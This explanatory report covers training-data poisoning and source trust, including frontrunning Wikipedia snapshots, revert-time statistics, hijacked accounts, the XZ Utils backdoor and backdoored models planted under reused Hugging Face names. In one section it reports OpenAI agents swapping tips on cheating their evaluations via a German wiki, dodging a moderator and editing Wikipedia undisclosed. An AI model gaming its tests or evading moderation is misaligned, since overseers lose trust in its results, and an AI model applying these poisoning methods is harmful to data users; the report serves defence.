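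Hijackers seem to choose their victims largely by convenience. APNIC's *Abuse of dangling DNS records on cloud platforms* (2024), which draws on research that tracked such takeovers over time, describes the selection as financially motivated, with attackers choosing whatever is cheap and easy to claim. The researchers rarely saw takeovers of abandoned IP addresses, because cloud companies usually assign these at random and an attacker can't count on getting a particular one. Some cloud companies have also made names harder to reclaim. Portal and Burton mention such protections in Microsoft's Azure, although Azure services were among those that Hazy Hawk took over.

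Only the organisation can delete its forgotten records, but a data team can decide how much of a domain it trusts. An allowlist entry for everything under cdc.gov would have included the hijacked pages in February 2025, while an entry for only the CDC's main website would have excluded them.

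## Copying Wikipedia: edits made just before a snapshot

Almost anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, so changing what the site publishes doesn't require taking over its domain. Builders trust it anyway because volunteers watch edits and revert bad ones by restoring an earlier version of the page. Wikipedia stores every version, so a revert takes seconds. Its editors also expect claims to have sources, and they keep public ratings of outside sources.

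Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, as Carlini and colleagues note. Someone who damages an article at a random moment is therefore unlikely to affect a training dataset.

But most builders don't take their text from the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping it and offers snapshots instead. For example, the developers of BERT, an early Google language model, advised others to download the latest snapshot. English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words in BERT's training data.

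A snapshot taken after a bad edit but before its reversal keeps the bad edit. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker deliberately edits an article just before a snapshot so that this happens. The attacker needs to control the article only briefly, whereas someone who buys a lapsed domain has to hold it until users download from it. The attack is also easy to miss afterwards, because a data team that checks the live article a week later will find nothing wrong with it.

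### How long bad edits last

The chance that a snapshot captures a bad edit depends on how quickly editors revert it. Planting bad edits and timing their removal would have been the most accurate test, but Carlini and colleagues considered that unethical. They instead used Wikipedia's public records of all edits from January 2021 to June 2022.

Editors usually leave a short comment with each change. The team counted an edit as a reversion if its comment contained one of a fixed set of words that editors use for this purpose. They assumed that the bad edit was the one immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. These are the approximate results for English Wikipedia:

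| Time since the bad edit | Share that editors had already reverted |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

Half of these edits disappeared almost at once, but about 32% lasted more than an hour. The true delays are probably longer. If the damage came from an earlier edit than the team assumed, their method gave too short a time. The figures also leave out bad edits that nobody reverted. But editors also revert honest mistakes and changes they disagree with, so not all of these edits were malicious.

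### An estimate for English Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues then estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. The estimate allows for edits that fail because Wikipedia has already copied the article or because editors revert them before the copy. It is far below 32% because the team generally used the values least favourable to the attacker when unsure of the timing.

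A single well-timed edit to an English Wikipedia article has an estimated 6.5% chance, on average, of ending up in the snapshot. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes this result as 6.5% of English Wikipedia being modifiable, which is easy to misread, because someone would have to edit every article to alter that share of the encyclopedia.

Carlini and colleagues say an attacker would probably not reach this rate, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers' IP addresses. They also chose the timing with hindsight, which favoured the attacker. However, they counted only one attempt per article, and an attacker who tried the same page repeatedly would have a better chance.

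They point out that 6.5% is still far more than earlier poisoning attacks needed, some of which altered only 0.01% of the training data. But the 6.5% is a share of Wikipedia's articles, not of a whole training dataset. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of The Pile, so 6.5% of its articles would be about 0.1% of that dataset. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* uses the same share as its example of what an attacker might control.

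Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their simple backdoor. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting that many altered articles into one snapshot would take nearly 4,000 edits, which Wikipedia's editors would probably notice. They would be less likely to notice a handful of edits on one subject, though it is unclear how much so few edits could change a model. Model builders probably wouldn't catch them either. The only Wikipedia filter the Olmo 3 team describes removes very short pages.

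### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset that developers often use to train multilingual models. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. By these estimates, 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. The team attributes this mainly to how the snapshot process works for smaller encyclopedias, rather than to slower moderation.

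These figures are rougher than the English one. No one on the team actively contributed to any Wikipedia, and they could recognise only some of the reversions in each language, many of them automated. Where edits were rare, their cautious method could produce a very low estimate, so a low figure doesn't mean a language's Wikipedia is safe.

Multilingual datasets also tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in the 104 languages with the largest editions. If a language has little other text online, an altered article makes up a larger share of the model's training text in that language.

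### Random order and a holding period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia makes snapshots. Both aim to keep a bad edit out of a snapshot unless it stays in place for longer than editors usually take to find it.

The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker could then no longer tell when Wikipedia would copy a particular article, and would have to keep the bad edit in place for the whole period. The team put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying takes 24 hours, an article is at risk only if its turn comes during the 2.5 hours after the edit. The share of articles protected is

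$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90$$

This assumes the attacker doesn't restore the edit from another account after editors remove it. The average of 2.5 hours also looks slightly low. If a tenth of bad edits last a day or more, as in the table above, they alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the edits that last between an hour and a day add more. The protection would then be somewhat below 90%.

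The second proposal is for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot for a set period after making it, then apply any corrections trusted moderators have made in the meantime before publishing it. Extending the window for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Only corrections from trusted moderators would count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text from the copy. The team considered this the more comprehensive defence. It doesn't depend on keeping the copy's timing unpredictable, and it delays the release by only a day.

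### Edits that stay in place

Both defences depend on somebody noticing the bad edit in time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this may not happen when an attacker spreads small changes over a long period and each one looks valid to a human reviewer. A longer wait doesn't help if reviewers see nothing to correct.

An editing campaign for animal welfare gives some idea of how such edits might affect a model, although it was not malicious. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced material about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as fast-food chains. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) describes the edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules. Editors had no obvious reason to revert them, so neither a random order nor a holding period would have kept them out of a snapshot.

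To test the effect of this material on small language models, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 passages from the campaign and another on 118 ordinary Wikipedia passages. On text about animal welfare, the model trained on campaign passages had a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the other copy and 11.9 for the original model. They also estimated how much each passage influenced a model trained on both sets. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the campaign in each of five training runs. For general questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten did, about as many as expected by chance.

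This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Half of the training passages came from the campaign, whereas such passages would make up a tiny fraction of a real dataset. The other half had nothing to do with animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect. The team measured how well the models predicted text rather than what a chatbot would tell a user. One of the three researchers also belongs to the campaign. But the study describes a real case in which a few volunteers made more than a hundred lasting edits on a subject they cared about.

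Thin moderation is a different problem. Even an obviously bad edit can stay up for days if nobody is looking. Carlini and colleagues calculated both sets of protection figures for English Wikipedia, which has an unusually large number of editors. A page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public project tracker of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, describes "a long tail of Wikipedias with very few active administrators or patrollers". Editors who work across many languages do much of the anti-vandalism work on these sites. A one-day holding period may be too short for these Wikipedias.

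A holding period that relies on trusted moderators offers no protection against the moderators themselves, who may sometimes be the problem. Brazilek and colleagues cite earlier research on how a small group took control of the governance of Serbo-Croatian editions of Wikipedia.

### One moderator and 15,000 edits

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI began to write on DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. The 25-year-old site is separate from Wikipedia, and anyone can edit it. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents' edits became an accidental test of how much volunteer moderation can handle.

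Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. They used the wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI was using to evaluate them. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, gives a range of 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months.

A moderator first noticed spam on the site on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026). Two weeks later the agents were making thousands of edits a week. The moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages one by one, every evening for six weeks. The agents responded by putting copies where they expected them to last longer.

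The activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, Nolan reports. The researchers who investigated the case took this as a sign that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. They had come across the edits only in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, according to Reuters. OpenAI has since described the incident as misalignment, in which an AI system doesn't follow human intentions.

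There is no sign that the agents were trying to influence training data. A large Wikipedia is also much better defended than DseWiki, which is more like small wikis that depend on one or two people. About 37,000 volunteers work on the German-language Wikipedia each month, and 5,000 of them are especially active, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Knowledge is human*.

For those sites, the incident makes the 2023 study less reassuring. Rate limits and bans work only if a site has them and someone enforces them. The deletions continued for six weeks, so a one-day holding period would probably have removed few of the agents' pages. A crawler that visited in mid-June could have stored a lot of machine-written text from a site that had been quiet for years.

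### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their findings. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on AI data security with the FBI and other agencies. According to CPO Magazine, the guidance describes frontrunning poisoning and uses Wikipedia snapshots as an example.

Wikimedia has not publicly documented a fix. It has rebuilt its export system and added new ways to score edits, but it doesn't appear to have announced a random copying order or a holding period.

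The Wikimedia Foundation decided in January 2026 to publish a new set of content exports, which it describes as "more stable", and to retire most of the older snapshot files (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The older system still produces one widely used file with the current text of articles. The Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page directs users of the older full copies to the new exports.

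The new exports come from a table that holds the current version of every page on every Wikimedia site. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) explains that this table was meant to save work for people who need only the latest text. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes how Wikimedia's engineers also added SHA-256 hashes. The hashes can't reveal frontrunning poisoning, because the bad edit is already in the file when Wikimedia computes them.

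According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the engineers also planned to check regularly for page versions that the new system had missed or stored incorrectly. This could matter for poisoning, since a missed version might be the one in which an editor removed a bad edit. According to a later complaint there, the data contains duplicate rows, the check may be inaccurate, and analysts are losing trust in the data.

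These project records cover reliability, speed and file layout, but not poisoning. The 6.5% estimate came from the older system, and nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for the new exports, so it is unclear whether the risk has gone up or down.

Wikimedia also has a revert-risk model, which estimates the probability that editors will revert a given edit. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial data service, supplies this estimate with each new version of an article. In an example from the service's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, the model gives an edit a 74% chance of being reverted. Customers can use the estimate to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next version.

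The score is one of several "credibility signals", which give customers some of the context that Wikipedia's editors use to make decisions. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that these are neither filters nor judgements of whether an article is true. Data teams have to decide for themselves what to reject.

Wikipedia's own moderators can use the scores as well. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold* describes a feature that lets a wiki act on a risky edit before the site saves it. An edit blocked at this point can't get into a snapshot. The feature doesn't cover newly created pages, because the model can't score them. Wikimedia's Automoderator tool can also revert edits automatically based on the scores, but each wiki has to configure it, and Wikimedia points out that the smallest wikis may lack the people or knowledge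 to do so.

### What a data team can do

Data teams can add their own holding period without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce one. Wikipedia publishes each article's edit history, so a team can take a snapshot, wait, and then use the later history to find edits in the snapshot that editors have since reverted.

Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, did something similar for the whole history of French Wikipedia to study how its editors work together. He hashed every version of every article. If a version was identical to one of the 15 before it, he counted it as a revert and the versions in between as reverted. Editors had reverted 5.3% of the 153.6 million versions up to April 2026. Joubert left out the reverted versions and the reverts, together 9.0% of all versions, so that vandalism and its removal would leave no trace in the record of changes to the text.

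A team could apply the same rule to a snapshot. If editors later reverted a version in the snapshot, the team would replace it with the last good version before it. The rule misses cases where an editor removes a bad sentence but keeps other changes, because the result doesn't exactly match any earlier version. It can also remove good edits that somebody reverted in an argument. It can't identify a bad edit at the very end of the history, which nobody has had time to revert, so the history has to extend well beyond the date of the snapshot.

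A simpler rule is to accept only versions that have stood for some time. Going by the English figures, a one-day wait would give editors time to catch about 90% of the bad edits they eventually revert. A longer wait would catch some of the rest, but would also leave out recent corrections and news. Time alone is unreliable on pages that few people visit, where a bad edit may have stood for a year because nobody read it. It is probably a better sign if other editors have since worked on the article and left the passage alone.

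Some pages may need a longer wait at certain times, such as politicians' pages before an election, but there is little research on how much longer. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied the pages of US politicians during the 2024 presidential election cycle. They note that few studies have looked at how Wikipedia's volunteers respond to pressure in such periods.

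Teams that don't want to process the full history can compare successive snapshots instead. A passage that appears in one snapshot but not in those before and after it is worth checking. Most such passages will be harmless, because editors constantly remove and rewrite text. Even excluding reverted edits, only 60.6% of the sentences ever added to French Wikipedia were still there in April 2026.

To compare snapshots, a team also has to tell a reworded sentence from a new one. Joubert measured the distance between two sentences $a$ and $b$ as

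$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{2M(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $M(a,b)$ is the number of matching characters and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the sentences. Identical sentences have a distance of 0, and sentences with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Joubert treated two sentences as versions of the same one if the distance was at most 0.5. In one of his examples, an editor changes "a political principle" to "a political ideology" in a French sentence about nationalism, which gives a distance of 0.14.

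This works well for following a sentence through its history, but a data team shouldn't ignore small distances. Adding "not" or changing a date can make a true sentence false while hardly affecting the score.

Revert-risk scores can help a team decide which changes to examine. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia has calculated thresholds for individual wikis at which the model wrongly flags 15% of acceptable edits. That error rate would be high for a tool that reverts edits automatically, because wrongful reverts could drive away new contributors. A mistake does less harm to a data team, which can use the previous version of the article and lose only a small improvement.

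The scores are less useful for subtle changes, because the model predicts what editors will revert and probably won't flag an edit that looks fine to them. They may also be less reliable in smaller languages. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a similar model for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. It uses a language model pretrained on about 100 languages, while Wikidata covers more than 300, and its developers warn that it may do worse in the under-represented ones. A data team working in one of those languages may need a speaker to read a sample of the recent changes.

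## Checking accounts and authors: hijacked logins and long-trusted contributors

Wikipedia's editors also judge a change by who made it. They look closely at a newcomer's rewrite of a disputed article but may not check an administrator's small correction. Forums and code-sharing sites work much the same way, and people who build datasets rely on these judgements when they select text by votes or code by stars.

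An account's reputation reflects its past, including its age, its votes, the special powers other users have given it and the work they have accepted. English Wikipedia has about a thousand elected administrators. Only fifteen people are interface administrators, who can change code that runs for every visitor, according to The Signpost (2026), a volunteer-written Wikipedia newspaper. When someone logs in, the site checks a password and perhaps a code from a phone, then credits the account with whatever they write. If someone else has the password, their text appears under the same name with the same standing.

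A trusted account can be unreliable for several reasons. Someone can steal or buy it and write under the same name. A newcomer can do good work for years to earn trust and then abuse it. A sincere contributor may have done poor work all along without anyone competent checking it.

These failures affect different parts of an account's history. If someone stole the account, the text from before the theft is as reliable as it was before. If a newcomer earned trust in order to abuse it, the early work may be sound, but it needs rechecking. If a sincere contributor was always unreliable, the oldest text is as doubtful as the newest, so a cut-off date won't separate good text from bad.

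### Stolen accounts

At 1:07 pm Eastern time on 23 April 2013, someone who had hijacked the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes and 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The post itself may have been visible for only four minutes, a figure that ASIS's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013) attributes to the broadcaster CNBC. The Associated Press (2013) reported that the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 150 points before recovering.

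A careful reader might have doubted the post straight away. *AP Twitter account hacked, makes false claim of explosions at White House* (2013) notes that it oddly capitalized "Explosions" and used the president's first name, which was unusual for an agency with a strict house style. The story also never appeared on AP's news wire, which other media use as their source, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*.

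The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, lost control of its X account in January 2024. At 4:11 pm, someone used it to post a false claim that the agency had approved funds that hold bitcoin. SEC staff posted a warning from the chair's account at 4:26, and by 4:42 they had deleted the false post and posted a correction on the hijacked account. The SEC (2024) later said that X had switched off the account's second login check in July 2023 at the staff's request, because staff were having trouble logging in. The check stayed off until after the hijacking.

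The SEC did approve such funds the next day. A data team that checked the post against later news would have found it more or less correct, although the SEC hadn't written it.

Both organisations publish their real announcements elsewhere, AP on its wire and the SEC on its website. A data team can take the text from those sources and leave out the social media accounts, losing very little. Most individual contributors have no second channel to compare with.

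Attackers also take over accounts in bulk. In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation locked 35,893 accounts after someone used automated logins to try leaked usernames and passwords. Bri, Kolbe and colleagues (2025), in *35,000 user accounts compromised, locked in attempted credential-stuffing attack*, report that apparently none of these accounts used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The Foundation had no evidence that the attackers were targeting particular users or communities.

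Wikipedia administrators have also had their accounts hijacked, as Thatcher (2018) describes in *Compromised admin accounts*. The Signpost reprinted this 2007 article in 2018 because the problem had come back. In 2025 Wikimedia extended compulsory two-factor authentication to interface administrators and two other groups with sensitive powers, and planned to add more groups in 2026.

### The Wikimedia incident of March 2026

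On 5 March 2026, accounts with advanced permissions began posting a Russian message meaning "closing the project" across Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate their work. It looked like a mass break-in, and some early reports described it as one. AIToolly's *Wikipedia Experiences Read-Only Mode After Mass Admin Account Compromise* (2026) reported that attackers had compromised several administrator accounts. A day later, *Week in review* (2026), a bulletin from the Australian security organisation AUSCERT, left open whether someone had taken over an account.

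Wikimedia's staff accidentally activated a dormant malicious script while reviewing the security of code written by users, according to a Wikimedia statement copied in Parkinsond's forum thread *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages*. The script was active for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, which Wikimedia has since restored. To stop it spreading, Wikimedia made all its projects read-only for about two hours and disabled users' scripts for most of the day. It found no reason to believe that Wikipedia was under attack or that anyone had obtained personal information, so there seems to have been no break-in.

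One mistake could affect so many accounts, according to The Signpost, because a Wikimedia employee had loaded the script while logged in to an account with very wide permissions, which gave the script the same permissions. It could then spread to other privileged users and make edits in their names. A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only* said the script had been on a user's page on Russian Wikipedia since 2024. The user probably didn't know it was running, according to The Signpost.

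Accounts of the incident differ on how long the read-only period lasted. The Signpost says it ran from about 16:00 to 17:00 UTC, but one user on Wikimedia Phabricator couldn't edit from 15:32, and Wikimedia (2026) gives a length of two hours in its weekly technical news. The Signpost quotes a count of about 4,000 altered pages. A commenter on Phabricator wrote that the script had affected only Meta-Wiki. If so, it probably did little or no damage to encyclopedia articles. Wikimedia cleaned up without rolling back its database, so nobody lost any edits.

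Wikimedia then restricted which outside sites users' scripts can load material from, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026).

The incident is useful to data teams because the accounts were genuine and still belonged to their owners, but the owners hadn't written the messages, so a check for stolen passwords would have found nothing. AI agents make it harder still to know who is writing. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that an investigation by the Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia allows bots only if their operators disclose them and its editors approve them, and neither had happened.

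### Years of good work before the harm

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in improvements. Lasse Collin, the volunteer who ran the project, was short of time, and several other accounts, which now look fake, pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have let an outsider run commands on affected computers.

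Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. The first bad release had been out for about five weeks and had mostly reached test versions of Linux rather than the stable ones most people use.

Collin had given Jia Tan access willingly, so there was no suspicious login to detect. Most of Jia Tan's work over the previous two years seems to have been ordinary maintenance, and the account would have passed any test of age, activity or acceptance by colleagues. Even the apparent support from other users was probably part of the deception.

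The XZ Utils attack targeted computers, and its harmful code was tiny compared with a training dataset. Nobody has documented a similar case in which a contributor spent years earning trust to influence a language model. But sites that accept text also rely on contributors' track records, and checking new contributors more closely than old ones wouldn't have helped against the XZ Utils attack.

### Contributors who were never reliable

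In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager had written at least 20,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia without being able to speak Scots, a language of Scotland closely related to English. The teenager was the site's most prolific author and also an administrator. Many of the articles were English with unusual spellings and words from a dictionary. The author had started at age 12 and meant no harm, but some of the articles had been online for about seven years.

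This account was old, very active and trusted with special powers, so by the usual measures it was one of the best on the site. Its style and subjects hadn't suddenly changed, so comparing its edits with earlier ones would have raised no alarm. A fluent Scots reader could have spotted the problem in a few articles, which is a good argument for the slow vetting by native speakers that Common Crawl describes for its Arabic list. There is little other Scots text online, so a model trained on these articles could have learned much of its Scots from someone who didn't know the language.

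The Wikimedia Foundation's report *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia* (2021) found that a group of administrators had controlled the site for roughly a decade. They used their powers against editors who disagreed with them and promoted a nationalist version of history, including of Croatia's fascist government in the Second World War. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised students not to use the site, but the distortions stayed up for years because the administrators who could have removed them defended them instead.

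The Croatian case is a problem for any method that relies on reversions. A data team that dropped every edit administrators had reverted would have kept the nationalist version and thrown away the corrections. Comparing the articles with other language editions' articles on the same events would probably have worked better, because the group did not control those editions.

### Accounts that hold code and datasets

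Sites that host code and datasets are also vulnerable because an account or its name can pass to someone else after its owner loses interest. The Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers publish Python software, treats a verified email address as strong evidence of who owns an account. If the address is on a domain that expires, the domain's next holder can receive the account's mail, including password resets. An attacker took over a package called ctx this way in 2022 and used it to deliver malware, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*.

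PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the fix. PyPI now checks daily whether the domains behind its users' email addresses are expiring. If a domain reaches the last stage in which its holder can still recover it, PyPI stops treating the address as verified and no longer sends password resets to it. By August 2025, it had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also have two-factor authentication, so old, inactive accounts are the most exposed, and these may well have the longest good records.

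The check doesn't detect a domain that is transferred without expiring, because PyPI assumes both parties agreed to the transfer. It would therefore miss a sale like that of TUAW, the Apple blog. Attackers can also get access without an expired domain. They have sent PyPI's users fraudulent emails to get their login details, and in another incident attackers stole some publishing tokens, which allow software to upload new versions. PyPI found no sign that they had used the tokens on PyPI.

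Data teams can borrow the idea for code. Git, the system that most software projects use to record changes, stores an email address with each change, so a team can check whether its most trusted authors' email domains have lapsed. But Git normally accepts whatever name and address users enter in their settings. The hosting site's record of which account uploaded the change is better evidence, and a cryptographic signature is better still.

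On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, someone could take over an author's name without breaking into the account. Each model's address consists of its author's name and its own name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register its name. Programs that still used the old model's address would then get whatever the new owner had put there. This is another case of residual trust, attached to an account name instead of a domain.

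Users are least likely to notice a takeover when the author has moved the model to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so users' code keeps working and they have no reason to update it. If the author later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops working and users get the stranger's model. If the author had simply deleted the model, users would at least have seen an error message for a while.

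To show that the risk was real, Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names and uploaded models that contained a backdoor. Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms still offered the original models and ran the replacements, which gave the researchers access to the computing environments where they ran. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models with missing authors and blocked those models from being deployed. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

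They tested models rather than datasets, but Hugging Face names datasets in the same two-part way, so the same caution makes sense for a team that downloads its data by name. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* passes on the standard advice to request one specific recorded version and keep a trusted copy. A version's identifier is computed from its contents, much like the hashes for image datasets, so a stranger who takes over the name can't put different files behind the old identifier.

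### What a data team can record

A data team has to know which account wrote what before it can check any account. Datasets built from web crawls usually record each page's address and crawl date but not its author. A forum thread can contain posts by dozens of people, and most pipelines turn it into one block of text. If the team later learns that an account was hijacked, it can find the affected posts only by searching for their wording.

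The remedy is to store an account identifier and a posting time with each post, article version or code change. A permanent account number is better than a display name, because people change their names and a stranger can take an abandoned one, as on Hugging Face. The account's creation date is also useful, because if the account is newer than the work it is known for, someone else has probably taken over the name. Teams that don't want to store personal details can replace each identifier with a scrambled code, as long as the same account always gets the same code.

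A team can use these records to look for sudden changes in an account's subject, writing style or rate of posting. An account that resumes posting after five years deserves more attention than one that posts every week. The AI agents on the German wiki for programmers would have been easy to spot by their posting rate alone, and AP's false post did not follow the agency's style. But none of these checks would have revealed the problem on Scots Wikipedia.

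A holding period like the one proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots takes less work than any of this. When it ends, the team checks whether the site has removed the text or suspended the account. How much this helps depends on how long the bad material stays up.

| Case | How long the content stood | Who noticed | Would a 30-day wait have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP's Twitter account, 2013 | 4 to 15 minutes | AP's staff | Yes |
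| SEC's X account, 2024 | About half an hour | The SEC's staff | Yes |
| Wikimedia script, 2026 | The script ran for 23 minutes; the clean-up took longer | Users and Wikimedia's staff | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | An engineer outside the project | Not the first bad release, which it would have missed by a few days |
| Scots Wikipedia, until 2020 | Up to about seven years | A Reddit user | No |
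| Croatian Wikipedia, until about 2020 | Up to about a decade | Other editors, journalists and a government minister | No |

These are famous cases, and the first two involved accounts with huge audiences. A hijacked account on a quiet forum could post for months before anyone complained, so a thirty-day wait is not safe for every site. But training datasets are often more than a year old by the time a model comes out, so most teams could wait even several months and lose little except recent news.

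### How well programs detect a change of author

Researchers have built programs that look for hijacked accounts. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes one called COMPA. It learns an account's habits from its past messages, such as the usual time of day, language, topics, links and posting application. It then measures how far a new message departs from those habits.

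A single odd message from an ordinary person means little, so for most accounts COMPA looked for groups of similar messages that were out of character for many of their senders. Companies and news agencies behave more consistently, so one odd message from them could be enough. The researchers found that COMPA would have caught three real attacks on such accounts. It also did not flag an American restaurant chain that faked a hack of its own account as a publicity stunt.

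A typical training dataset lacks much of this evidence, because it has the words but not the time of posting or the application used. Programs that work from the words alone have a harder task. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in analysing authorship, has asked entrants to find the points in a text where the author changes. The best programs do very well when the topic changes with the author, but clearly worse when the whole text is on the same topic. A hijacker who keeps to the account's usual topics would be an example of the harder case.

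There seem to be no published error rates for the task that a data team actually has, which is to find changes of author among millions of accounts over several years. False alarms would probably be the main difficulty. If a fraction $p$ of accounts have changed hands, and a program flags a fraction $t$ of those and a fraction $f$ of all the others, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

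$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one account in a thousand has changed hands, and that a program catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts, it would raise about 10,900 alarms, and only 900 of them, or about 8%, would be correct. The result would be similar for any rare event. Such a program is more useful for choosing which accounts a person should check than for deleting text automatically.

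Chatbots have probably made writing style a weaker clue than it was in 2015. Someone who starts using a chatbot to write may look like a different author, and a hijacker can ask a chatbot to imitate the account's earlier posts.

Nobody seems to have measured how much text from hijacked accounts reaches training datasets. Graf and colleagues' work on planted comments comes closest, but posting a comment doesn't require a trusted account, so we can't infer much about hijacked accounts from their result. A direct measurement would require a dated list of known hijackings, part of which could come from public records such as Wikimedia's log of locked accounts. It would also require datasets that record who wrote each passage, and few do.

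## Trusted sources that change without being attacked

A source can become less reliable without anyone stealing a password or taking over a domain. A new owner may lower its standards, or honest contributors may start pasting in text from chatbots. The checks described so far mostly detect changes in who controls a source, so they would often miss these problems.

### CNET's machine-written articles

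The American technology site CNET was more than 20 years old when Red Ventures, a digital marketing company, bought it in October 2020. Unlike the revived blogs, CNET kept its staff writers and went on publishing as usual. But executives pressed the writers to cover advertisers more favourably, in news stories as well as reviews, according to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2*, part of Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

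By November 2022, CNET's editors were using a language model built by Red Ventures to produce articles on personal finance. *CNET pauses its practice of writing news articles with AI* describes how they published some of the output whole and worked other passages into articles written by people. More than 70 of these articles appeared under the byline "CNET Money Staff". CNET didn't formally disclose the practice until two other news sites, Futurism and The Verge, exposed it. CNET then paused the practice and corrected over half of the articles. One of them, on compound interest, had given the first year's earnings on $10,000 saved at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300.

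A data pipeline would probably have accepted these articles. A neatly written explanation of compound interest resembles the educational text that many quality classifiers score highly, and CNET had the links and domain registration of a respected site.

### Wikipedia's dated ratings

Wikipedia's editors noticed the problem because they have to decide which sources an article may cite. When they repeatedly discuss the same source, they summarise those discussions in an entry on the perennial sources list. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable". Editors can also *deprecate* a source, which generally prohibits its use. Blacklisting is a separate step, mostly for spam. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, the software rejects an edit that links to a blacklisted site, but editors can still technically add a link to a deprecated one.

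Most entries give one rating for the whole source. For CNET, the editors split the site's history into three periods:

| When CNET published the article | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2020 | Generally reliable on technology | Red Ventures had not yet bought the site |
| October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus | Pressure on writers to favour advertisers |
| From November 2022 | Generally unreliable | Inaccurate machine-written articles, and unresolved concerns about advertisers |

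A data team with only one score for CNET would have to choose between throwing away more than two decades of sound articles and keeping the bad ones. A random sample of pages would probably include none of the seventy articles, because they are a tiny part of CNET's archive. With a dated rating, the team can keep the old articles and drop or recheck the new ones.

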